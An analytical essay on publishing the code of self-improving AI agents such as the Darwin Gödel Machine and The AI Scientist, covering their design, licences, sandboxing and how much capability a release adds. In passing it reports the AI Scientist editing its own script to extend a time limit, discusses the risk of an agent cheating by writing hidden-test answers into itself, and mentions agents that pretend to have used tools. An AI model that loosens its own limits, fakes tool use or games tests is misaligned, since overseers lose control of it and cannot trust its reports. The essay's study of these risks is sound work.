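# Releasing the Code of Self-Improving AI Agents: Benefits, Misuse and Publication Norms

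## What is a self-improving agent, and what is released when its code is published?

A self-improving agent is a computer program, built around a large AI model, that rewrites parts of its own code, tests the result and keeps the changes that test well. The idea long predates any working example. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, later described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, so researchers now let the program change its code, then run the new version on a set of test problems and look at the score instead.

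Several groups have put the source code of such systems online. Here, an *open release* means publishing source code so that anyone can download, run and alter it, whatever the exact licence. Other scientists can then check the work and build on it, and so can anyone else, for any purpose. Open releases differ in which parts of the system they include, and they often leave out the AI model itself.

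### The model and the scaffold

The AI model at the centre is a *foundation model*: a large pretrained network, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. A foundation model that answers one question and stops is not yet an agent. It becomes one when a programmer puts it inside a *scaffold*: code that calls the model again and again, prompts that tell it what the job is, and tools through which it can act. (Some researchers say "harness" instead. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, count memory stores, skill libraries and stopping rules as part of it too.)

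The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, starts from a deliberately small coding agent (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). The agent uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic runs on its own servers, and has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other displays and writes only whole files, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change a single line. A prompt gives the location of a software project, a description of a problem in it and the way to run its tests. The model then chooses which tool to use at each step.

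Apart from the model, all of this is text in ordinary files. A coding agent edits such files, so it can also edit its own scaffold. The resulting changes were ordinary software engineering. One let the editing tool show a chosen range of lines. Another let it replace a passage inside a file, and returned an error if the passage occurred more than once. A third made the agent start again if it had changed nothing or only test files, up to three attempts in all. Later versions produced several solutions and called a model to pick the best. These changes gave the model better tools and more attempts, but its weights stayed the same.

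### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A run begins with an archive that holds only the starting agent, and goes through 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

The program first draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents with high scores and few offspring. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its benchmark tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its stake in the draw is

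$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its probability is that stake divided by the sum of all stakes. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a stake of 0.5. A childless agent at 20% has about 0.047, so the program picks the better one roughly ten times as often. Once the better agent has nine working children its stake has fallen to 0.05, and the two are nearly level. Short of a perfect score, no agent's chance ever drops to zero.

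Then comes a diagnosis of what the parent does badly. In their main text Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own benchmark logs. Their appendix is more exact: a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does the reading. It receives the parent's source code, the log of a failed attempt at a task, the solution the parent produced, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It must propose exactly one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, worded as a ticket that a software engineer could pick up. The researchers chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time, and they see no obstacle in principle to letting the agent do this step itself. Still, in the system as they ran it, the "self" in self-improvement covers the editing and not the diagnosis. (Showing the hidden tests to o1 also opens an obvious way to cheat, namely writing the answers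 into the agent. The researchers went through logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of it.)

The parent now works on the ticket as it would on any other, with its own codebase as the project. This produces a child, a second agent with somewhat different code. The parent stays in the archive unchanged.

Testing proceeds in stages because benchmark runs cost money. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the child first attempts ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.

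A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. Zhang and colleagues keep weaker agents because they may be stepping stones to better ones. The ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored below their parents, and each had a later descendant that outscored every agent before it.

Throughout, the agent could not change the models' weights, the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, or the benchmark that supplied the scores. The archive procedure is also code, so an agent could in principle be allowed to edit it, but the researchers kept it fixed because they lacked the computing budget. Sakana AI, a company that co-developed the system, lists retraining the model as future work in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

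### The AI Scientist automates research, not itself

Sakana AI had released another system, The AI Scientist, in 2024 with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It takes a machine-learning topic and tries to produce a finished research paper about it. According to Sakana AI, a person supplies a template, a small working codebase on the topic plus the style files for a paper. The system brainstorms research ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It edits the template to implement an idea, runs the experiments, plots the results and makes notes on them. It then writes a paper from the notes, and a model acting as a peer reviewer grades the paper and comments on it. The company put the cost at about $15 per paper.

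The AI Scientist also has a loop, since earlier ideas and reviews feed into later ideas. The loop accumulates ideas and results, but the same program writes every paper. The system did occasionally edit its own execution script, for instance to extend a time limit that its experiments had overrun. However, no step of the pipeline tested these edits or carried them forward, so they are not self-improvement in the DGM's sense.

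The AI Scientist belongs in the same discussion because it does research on machine learning. Its demonstration topics were diffusion models (the usual technique behind image generators), language models, and the way small networks sometimes generalise long after they have memorised their training data. Developers could use a good enough result in these areas to train a later model, which a later AI Scientist could then use. Sakana AI names "self-improving AI research in a closed-loop system using open models" as a goal. For now, people would have to apply the results to new models themselves, and the company reports that the system sometimes implements its ideas wrongly or compares them unfairly with existing methods.

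### Scaffold changes, weight changes and recursion

Changing a scaffold and changing a model's weights have different limits. A scaffold edit is a few lines of readable text that a person can review, undo, or carry over to another model, and it requires little beyond testing. A weight change requires training, and nobody can tell what it does by reading the new weights. In STaR, one of the simplest self-training methods, a model writes out reasoning for many problems, the program keeps the reasoning that reached correct answers, and training on those examples adjusts the weights before the next round.

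Editing the scaffold alone seems to help most where the difficulty lies in handling files, tools and long tasks. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built SICA, a system similar to the DGM in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. These edits helped a great deal with long software tasks but little with competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On those, the reasoning model inside the system already scored 87% and 79% by itself, while the whole system averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some additions interrupted the model's own reasoning.

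Robeyns and colleagues expect higher risks from systems that also update their weights. But Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can roll back a bad weight update, whereas a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share can spread. I think the two points are compatible, because weight changes affect a single system more deeply but scaffold changes spread more easily between systems. That ease of spreading matters more once the code is public.

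Neither kind of change is by itself *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement. A test for that has to check whether improved agents make better edits, and the DGM experiments include a fair attempt. In a control run, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every edit, whichever agent in the archive it was editing. Of the 80 agents produced in that run, 26 could still edit code, compared with 41 of 80 when the evolving agents did their own editing. So the improved agents seem to have been better at modifying agents, at least in the sense of breaking them less often. But this is one run per condition on SWE-bench, over 80 steps, and it cannot show that the gains would continue. The researchers also say that the fixed foundation model limits the system, and they assume that a better benchmark score means a better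 self-modifier.

Chen and colleagues offer a vocabulary for sorting such systems, along two axes. One is what the system improves:

- its behaviour in use, including its scaffold (they call this deployment-time self-evolution);
- its weights, through a training phase that runs on data or rewards it generates (training-time self-iteration);
- the tests, judges or reward models that define "better" (self-evaluation);
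- AI research itself (auto research).

The other axis is loop closure, meaning who validates an improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test score drives the process, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review.

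The survey discusses the DGM under deployment-time self-evolution and the AI Scientist under auto research. By its definitions the DGM fits best as human-on-the-loop: no person approved individual edits, but the researchers monitored the runs, reviewed the changes and deployed none of the resulting agents. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the work they surveyed at this level. Their nearest published example of a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, and the model it produced placed 8th of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. People had still fixed the objective and the space of options. (The survey is a preprint, and one person did the sorting of papers, so its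 categories are more useful than its counts.)

Researchers use "open-ended" in two senses. Zhang and colleagues call the DGM "open-ended" because its archive preserves many lines of descent. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for recursive self-improvement in which systems also modify their own criteria of improvement, and they call systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator, such as the DGM, "bounded".

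### What a release contains

"The code is public" can mean several things, because the parts of a self-improving agent can be released separately. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository and paper (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) together include most of these parts.

| Part | What the DGM's authors published | What it lets a recipient do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Pseudocode, selection formula, experimental settings | Understand the method and rebuild it |
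| Search code | The outer loop, the starting agent and its tools | Run the search, or adapt it to another model or goal |
| Prompts | The instructions for diagnosis and editing | Reuse them in a different system |
| Evaluation harness | Code for running the two coding benchmarks | Score agents, and so supply the signal the search needs |
| Run logs | Model outputs from the paper's experiments | Check the claims and look for cheating |
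| Improved agents | Code changes behind the best agents, in the paper's appendix | Use the result without repeating the search |
| Model weights | None | Where available: run and retrain the model without its developer's permission |

The rows overlap because the paper prints the diagnosis prompts in full along with the pseudocode. A capable programmer could reconstruct much of the search without the repository, so withholding the code while publishing a paper this detailed would probably do little more than slow that programmer down.

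Someone who receives an improved agent has a finished tool and can skip the search that produced it, which took about two weeks and an estimated $22,000 in model fees. With the search code, they would have to run a search themselves, but they could change what it produces by changing how agents are scored. Zhang and colleagues did this when they replaced the usual benchmark score with a measure of how often the agent pretended to have used a tool, left almost all the other settings alone, and ran the search again. Someone with a harmful purpose could do the same if they could write a test that measured success at it.

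Logs may be the most valuable part of a release for checking a paper's claims, and they look the most harmless. But people also use records of agents at work to train models. Robeyns and colleagues offer their framework partly to researchers who want to train language models on tool use, so releasing a scaffold can contribute to changes in other models' weights.

The missing weights matter because a scaffold does nothing without a model. To run the DGM as published, a user needs accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which can refuse service or enforce their terms of use. The companies lose that control if the user rewrites the scaffold to call an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Scientist can already use open models. Sakana AI tested it with models such as DeepSeek and Llama-3 as well as proprietary ones, though in 2024 the proprietary models wrote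 better papers.

Almost everything in the table is *dual use*, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to their own work. They write that a stronger coding agent can help maintain software but could also help someone create harmful code, and they judge that the research benefits outweigh the risks.

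## Which systems have been released, and on what terms?

Zhang and colleagues acted on that judgement and put the DGM's code online in May 2025. Sakana AI and its university partners had already released two versions of The AI Scientist, in August 2024 and April 2025. These three releases are the best documented of their kind. Four of the DGM's five authors also worked on The AI Scientist, so the terms of the three releases reflect the choices of one group of researchers more than any settled practice in the field.

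The most common licence among them is Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the copyright notices and mark their changes. The most common safety measure is Docker, a program that runs other software in a container, a partly isolated environment on the same computer.

| System | Date | What the authors published | Licence | Safety conditions | Stated reason |
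|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (v1) | August 2024 | Code, prompts, three templates, example papers, experimental results | Apache 2.0 at launch, later a custom licence | Containment left to the user; the later licence requires disclosure of AI use in papers | Informing the public about AI-written papers (given in 2026, for the project as a whole) |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | April 2025 | Code that works without templates, prompts, technical report | Accounts conflict: Apache 2.0 or the custom licence | Advice to use Docker; disclosure under the custom licence | Fostering further development of the technology |
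| Darwin Gödel Machine | May 2025 | Search code, starting agent, prompts, benchmark code, run logs | None named in the setup instructions | Docker setup; users accept the risks | Research benefits outweigh the risks |

### The two versions of The AI Scientist

Sakana AI created the repository for the first version on 12 August 2024. By early December other GitHub users had made 1,167 forks (copies under their own accounts), according to Ecosyste.ms' *The AI Scientist*, an entry in an index of open-source software. The release was unusually complete, with the prompts, worked examples and papers written by the system included alongside the code. It was also narrow, because users needed a template for each topic and Sakana AI supplied three. *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)*, an entry in an online catalogue of research agents, gives the release full marks for transparency but one point out of three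 for the range of inputs it accepts. It also notes that the program runs code written by a language model and that users are responsible for security.

The repository also contains the Automated Reviewer, which grades finished papers. The current version has a model write five independent reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the *Nature* paper on the project, compared these decisions with those of a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024. On the same measure, agreement between two human committees that judged one set of papers at another conference was 66%.

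However, the Automated Reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, against 17% in the human comparison. It offset this by rejecting far fewer of the papers that the conference had accepted. A reviewer this lenient is a weak filter for someone who generates papers in bulk. One limitation of the first version listed in the catalogue entry is the weak correlation between the system's self-review and outside peer review.

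Version 2 of The AI Scientist removed the need for a template. Sakana AI published the code and a technical report, which it announced in a 7 April 2025 update to *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). According to the report's abstract, the purpose was to foster the technology's future development.

A user of version 2 describes a research topic in a text file, and the system writes its own starting code. Its experiments then go through four stages:

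1. a preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic prototype runs;
2. tuning, which ends when training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets;
3. the main research agenda;
4. ablation studies, which remove parts of the method to see which ones matter.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree in which each node holds one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images detects problems in the plots, the system labels the node as buggy. It then picks several nodes to extend, sometimes trying to repair a buggy one and otherwise refining a promising one that works. At the end of the stage, a model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next. Lu and colleagues report that a whole run takes from several hours to more than 15. Hoang Yell, in the blog post *AI Scientist-v2*, puts the model fees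 at roughly $20 to $25.

The second release has a much wider range than the first, but Yell and Skila AI, a directory of AI repositories, both say it succeeds less often than the first version does on topics with a good template. Both also repeat Sakana AI's advice to run the program in a Docker container. Yell explains that the system can start processes, reach the web and install packages during its experiments. As far as these accounts show, users can still run the program without a container.

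### How the AI Scientist's licence changed

The first version appeared under Apache 2.0, and Ecosyste.ms still recorded that licence on 3 December 2024. The repository's README (its introductory file) later named a different one, the AI Scientist Source Code License. Sakana AI derived it from the Responsible AI License, a *behavioural-use licence*, which permits use of code or models but forbids or requires certain conduct. The best-known requirement in the new licence is that people who use the system to produce a scientific paper must state that they used AI. Yell describes this as a legal duty on anyone who publishes the output of version 2, and Skila AI reports that the repository supplies the wording for the statement.

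The date of the licence change is hard to determine. The catalogue entry *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)*, scored on 18 May 2026, lists the first version under an "Other" licence not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. That places the change between December 2024 and May 2026. However, Lu and colleagues stated in *Nature* on 25 March 2026 that both repositories carry Apache 2.0, and the article's preprint, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), repeats this.

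Either the *Nature* statement was correct when it appeared and the first version's licence changed within the next eight weeks, or the statement was already out of date. The second possibility is plausible, since the authors had submitted the article in July 2025 and statements about code availability rarely get much attention in revision. Yell and Skila AI both describe version 2, but neither gives a date that would show which explanation is right.

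None of these sources gives a reason for the change. In its 2026 post on the *Nature* article, Sakana AI says it watermarks all the papers its system writes, recommends that other researchers do the same, and calls for clear norms on AI-generated research. The new licence's disclosure rule makes part of that recommendation a condition of use. Encouraging disclosure is therefore a plausible motive for the change, but this is an inference.

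Apache 2.0 grants rights that the owner cannot revoke, so anyone who copied the first version in 2024, including the owners of the 1,167 forks, can keep using and sharing that copy without the disclosure duty. The custom licence can bind only people who take the code under the new terms. Users can find out which obligations apply to them from the licence file in the version they downloaded.

The disclosure duty also addresses only the risk that reviewers and readers will mistake a machine-written paper for a human one. It does not cover code that damages the user's computer, or a user who directs the system to a dangerous topic.

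### Withdrawing the papers and releasing the program

Lu and colleagues were more cautious about submitting the system's papers than about releasing the system. For a peer-review test that Sakana AI announced in 2025, they submitted three manuscripts written by version 2 to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop focused on the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. They had permission from the conference leadership, the workshop organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might have.

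One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers told the team that they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it because they had decided before submission to withdraw all three manuscripts regardless of the reviews. Lu and colleagues explain that they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it.

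(The result itself was modest. People on the team had picked the three manuscripts from a larger output, the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and the other two manuscripts fell short. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.)

The team kept one paper out of the workshop to avoid a precedent, then published a program that anyone could use to write more. These decisions are compatible, because withdrawal kept an unlabelled category of work out of the published record for now, while the code let other scientists examine the system that produced it. But the experiment's safeguards were the permissions, the warning to reviewers and the promise to withdraw, and these do not bind other people who use the code. A user could submit a generated paper to another workshop without any of them, and Apache 2.0 would not require that user to mention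 the AI.

The ethics discussion in the *Nature* article only touches on this. Lu and colleagues name five concerns about automated paper-writing: it could overwhelm peer review, inflate researchers' credentials, reuse other people's ideas without credit, eliminate scientists' jobs, and lead to unethical or dangerous experiments. They refer readers to the supplement for more detail and add that open-ended AI needs further safety research.

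Each of those concerns depends partly on how many people can run such a system, and for what purpose. For instance, one team that asks permission first poses little danger to peer review. But the main text does not weigh the release of the code against any of the five concerns. Its code availability statement lists the addresses of the two repositories and the licence, but includes no guidance on who should use them or how.

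Sakana AI comes closer to a justification in its post, writing that responsible development includes informing the public that AI-generated papers are possible and sometimes match human work. This is a good argument for announcing the result, but a public demonstration with published papers would be enough for that. Releasing the code makes the claim easier to check, though the company does not argue this in the post. It does say that it expects others to adapt "the playbook we've published" to other fields, which it presents as a benefit.

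That expectation is especially relevant to the fifth concern. The present system runs experiments only on computers, but Lu and colleagues suggest extending the approach to fields where machines can carry out physical experiments, such as chemistry in automated laboratories. A dangerous experiment is a more serious possibility there than in a study of small neural networks. Anyone who extends the system this way could start from the published code, under whichever licence came with their copy.

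### The DGM's release plan and its repository

Zhang and colleagues went further than the AI Scientist team by addressing the release itself in the DGM paper's ethics statement. They promised to release the code with sandboxing on by default, with guardrails, and without components that grant elevated access. (A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach or change.) The repository's setup instructions show how many of these safeguards users encounter in practice.

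Of the promises, sandboxing is most clearly reflected in the setup instructions. Users enter their OpenAI and Anthropic account keys, then check that Docker works before they install the other software, download the two coding benchmarks and start the search with a single command. The instructions include the Docker container in the normal setup rather than only recommending it.

The promise about elevated access is harder to assess. If users get a permission error from Docker, the instructions are to add their own account to the computer's Docker group. This is a routine fix, but Docker warns in its documentation that members of the group have root-level privileges, which amount to full control of the machine. The command applies to the user's account and not to the agent inside the container, so it does not directly break the promise. However, the program managing the containers may run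 with more privileges than an ordinary program.

The README describes no guardrails apart from Docker and a written warning. Its short list of folders covers tools, prompts, benchmark code, analysis scripts and tests of the system, but the code may contain smaller protections that the list doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues warn users that the repository runs untrusted code written by a model. They consider overtly malicious behaviour "highly unlikely" under their current settings and with the models they use, but caution that the code may still act destructively because the model is not capable enough or not well aligned. They add that anyone who uses the repository acknowledges and accepts these risks.

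That assurance covers the authors' own configuration, but recipients can change both the settings and the model, and trying a newer model is likely to be one of the first things they do. The acceptance line does not require any particular conduct, so a user who turns off the container or lets the agent reach the internet breaks no rule in it and simply takes on the risk.

The release does not include human oversight, and code could hardly supply it. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that they took two precautions in all their experiments, sandboxing and human oversight. They could package the sandboxing as a Docker setup, but the oversight consisted of researchers who watched the runs and read the changes, so every new user has to provide it again.

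The published run logs do help with oversight after the fact, since outsiders can look through them for misbehaviour without starting a new run.

The legal terms are less clear than the safety terms. Zhang and colleagues describe all their code as open-sourced, but the README names no licence. Without a licence, copyright law reserves most rights to the authors, and others may read the code without clear permission to change and redistribute it. This probably matters more to a company's lawyers than to researchers, many of whom ignore it.

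### Other releases, and systems described without code

Two smaller projects from the same period are Gödel Agent (2024) and SICA (2025). Gödel Agent is a single system that both solves tasks and rewrites itself. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a forerunner of the DGM, but argue that such systems can be good at their tasks without being good at modifying themselves. SICA was shared partly to help others train language models on tool use.

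By contrast, Google DeepMind did not publish the code for AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select which changes to keep. The company described it in a white paper in May 2025, the same month as the DGM, and planned an early-access programme for selected academics instead of a code release. This is a form of *gated access*, in which only approved users can work with a system. Google had already used AlphaEvolve to make its own data centres and model training more efficient, so commercial value is an obvious reason to keep the code private, though not necessarily the only one.

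In September 2025 Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program of the same general type, because, it argued, closed code had kept other researchers from adopting and extending the method. The company was more specific here than in its arguments for releasing The AI Scientist, because it named a group that closed code had shut out. The release also shows that one developer's decision to withhold code has little effect once the method is public and another group is willing to build its own version.

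## How much capability does the released code give to others?

Other coding agents were already available to download before the DGM was released, so the release gives people only the abilities they didn't already have. Researchers call the added danger from harmful abilities the *marginal risk* of the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, applies this idea to open-weight models. In its framework, an assessor names a specific threat, estimates how serious it would be without the release and how well existing defences handle it, and then asks what the release adds.

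For a scaffold, the comparison should hold the foundation model fixed, because the user has to obtain the model separately. Suppose a model scores $s_{\text{new}}$ on some task inside the released scaffold, and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ inside the scaffolds that were already public. The release then adds

$$\Delta = s_{\text{new}} - \max(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

$\Delta$ can be negative, in which case a well-informed user has no reason to switch. It is only a first step towards estimating marginal risk, because benchmark scores don't measure harm. But if $\Delta$ is close to zero for some ability, the release can't have added much risk through that ability.

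Papers on self-improving agents usually emphasize the gain over the starting agent. That gain is the right measure of whether the search worked, but it can greatly overstate how much capability the released code gives others.

### What the DGM's search achieved

Zhang and colleagues raised the DGM's score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. A separate search raised its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents' code in both searches and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, attempted the Polyglot exercises. These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced both models several times.

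The Polyglot run shows how much luck can creep into such scores. During the search, the program tested agents on a sample of 50 exercises, and the best agent scored 38.0% there. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%. The sample was not simply easier, since the starting agent scored 14.0% on it and 14.2% on everything. When a program picks the top scorer out of dozens of noisy measurements, the winner tends to be partly good and partly lucky. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% may be a little generous for the same reason, because it comes from 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and the same tasks helped to identify the best agent. (The Polyglot search itself is repeatable. Three runs averaged 40.7% on the sample, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.)

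The two-week SWE-bench run cost roughly $22,000, most of which seems to have gone on testing. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350, so testing the 41 working agents would cost about $14,000 at that rate. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini cost $5. The cost of running the released search therefore depends heavily on which test the user chooses, and someone with a cheap test could run it on or near a hobbyist's budget.

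Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked by hand, but the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In a separate review, Epoch AI rated the risk of contamination as high, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, and found that a human engineer could fix most of the problems in under an hour. The agent's 50.0% score is therefore a poor estimate of how well it would do on unfamiliar private code. Comparisons between scaffolds that use the same model should be more reliable, since they all draw on whatever that model has memorised.

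### The gain over what was already public

Zhang and colleagues also tested the starting agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run with other models, without any further search. With o3-mini, the starting agent scored 23.0% and the best agent scored 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 19.0% and 59.5%. That 40.5-point gain could easily be mistaken for the amount of capability that the release gives to others.

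The 19.0% starting score is a problem because it comes from a deliberately basic agent that could edit only whole files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored one percentage point lower in this scaffold. *Satori-SWE* (2025), a paper about training smaller models to repair software, lists a 7-billion-parameter model at 18.2% on the full benchmark, in a scaffold designed for it. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the DGM's starting agent did about as well as a far smaller model with suitable tools.

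Hand-built scaffolds did much better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Satori-SWE* also lists SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold from academic researchers, at 58.2%. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reports that OpenHands, another open-source agent, solved 60.6% with one attempt per task and 66.4% when a separately trained model chose among five attempts. Augment Code, a programming-tools company, published the code of an agent that scored 65.4% with help from OpenAI's o1, and described it in *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025).

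| Scaffold, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Score | Lead of the DGM's best agent (59.5%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM starting agent | 19.0% | +40.5 points | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-agent | 58.2% | +1.3 | *Satori-SWE* |
| OpenHands, one attempt | 60.6% | −1.1 | Wang |
| Augment Code's agent, with o1 | 65.4% | −5.9 | Augment Code |
| OpenHands, five attempts | 66.4% | −6.9 | Wang |

Compared with the public alternatives, the gain of 40.5 points shrinks to between +1 and −7. The comparison is rough. The DGM's figures come from 200 tasks and the others from 500, and with 200 tasks a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-point difference isn't meaningful. The DGM's 200 tasks also seem slightly harder than average, but its search had added repeated attempts and a step that selects among solutions, so the last two rows of the table may be the fairest match.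 OpenHands and Augment Code reported their own products' scores, but Trae, a rival coding tool, scored between 60.6% and 62.6% in single attempts with the same model, which makes OpenHands' figure easy to believe.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison, because Zhang and colleagues calculated OpenHands' score on the same 200 tasks they used. OpenHands scored 51.0%, one percentage point above the DGM's best agent. Neubig and Wang (2024) had announced that version in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* on 1 November 2024, almost seven months before the DGM appeared, with a score of 53% on the full benchmark. Anthropic had reported 49% with the same model in a scaffold that also had only two tools. The DGM's two-week search mostly recovered what engineers had already worked out and released.

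Zhang and colleagues say their best agent is comparable to the leading open-source agent but falls short of the best closed ones. Their claim is that a program found the design by itself. If the release does add capability, it is more likely to come from the search code than from the finished agent.

Here too, the fair comparison is with methods that were already public, and two of the paper's control experiments approximate those methods. In one, the original agent made every edit, as in the earlier Automated Design of Agentic Systems. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and cost about $10,000. In the other, the program always chose the best agent so far as the parent, as SICA does, and it reached 39.7%. The full DGM reached 50.0%. Someone using the released code to run a search therefore gained 10 or 11 points over the older methods, at more than twice the price of the cheaper one.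 On the Polyglot sample, the gain was 8 to 10 points. These gains are positive but much smaller than 40.5.

The best evidence that the finished agent adds capability also comes from Polyglot. With o3-mini, it clearly outscored Aider, a popular open-source agent whose developers had tested it against this benchmark for over a year. But Aider's own leaderboard allows a second try after the agent has seen the test results, while Zhang and colleagues gave every agent a single try without them.

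But the advantage nearly disappeared with stronger models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0% on Polyglot and the evolved one 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but gains of about one point are weak evidence for that. A user who kept the starting agent and replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained 17.8 points, more than the 16.5 that the search produced.

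Transfer between benchmarks was better. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Perhaps tools for editing large codebases also help with small exercises, while habits suited to single-file exercises help less in a large codebase.

### What newer models do to old code

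Code published in May 2025 can run with a model released later. A user can usually switch to the newer model by changing a name in a configuration file, perhaps with some repairs where the interface has changed, so the code's developer doesn't have to release anything new.

Scores on SWE-bench's public leaderboard suggest how much a newer model can add. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reproduces the official scores of 107 submissions. An entry labelled "tools" scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and another with the same label scored 72.4% with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, a gain of 23.4 points in seven months. SWE-agent scored 58.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers may have changed the scaffolds between entries, so some of the gain may not come from the models. Still, by the end of the month the DGM came out,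 a newer model in a fairly plain scaffold had beaten the DGM's best result by almost 13 points.

The AI Scientist shows a similar trend in less well-defined work. In the *Nature* article, Yamada and colleagues ran the system with a range of models from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and their Automated Reviewer graded the papers. Papers from later models scored higher, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.517$). On average, papers from the most recent models scored close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. Scores also rose as the system used more computation on each paper. The researchers infer that future versions will be substantially more capable as models improve.

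The Automated Reviewer is the weak point of this experiment. It is lenient, and because it is a language model, it may give newer models higher scores for fluent prose as well as for better science. Some of the trend is probably real, because newer models also write code that fails less often, but its slope is uncertain.

Not every scaffold benefits from a better model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score of the DGM's starting agent fell from 20.0% to 19.0%, while the evolved agent's rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The starting agent's tools force the model to retype entire files, which limits how much a better model can help. A well-made scaffold is therefore more likely than a crude one to become more capable after its release, so tests run on the day of release may underestimate it.

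However, newer models also raise the scores of every other public scaffold. Someone with the DGM's code can certainly do more now than in 2025, but so can someone with OpenHands, and $\Delta$ is the gap between their abilities. $\Delta$ would grow only if the released scaffold made better use of new models than its competitors do. There is little sign of that for the DGM, and the Polyglot results suggest the opposite, since the gap between the starting and evolved agents nearly closed with stronger models.

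The models that a user can download matter most here, because no company can switch them off. *Satori-SWE* lists several models inside the same scaffold, Agentless, which makes it possible to compare the models alone:

| Model in Agentless | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | closed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% | open |
| OpenAI o1 | 48.0% | closed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | open |
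| GPT-4o | 38.8% | closed |

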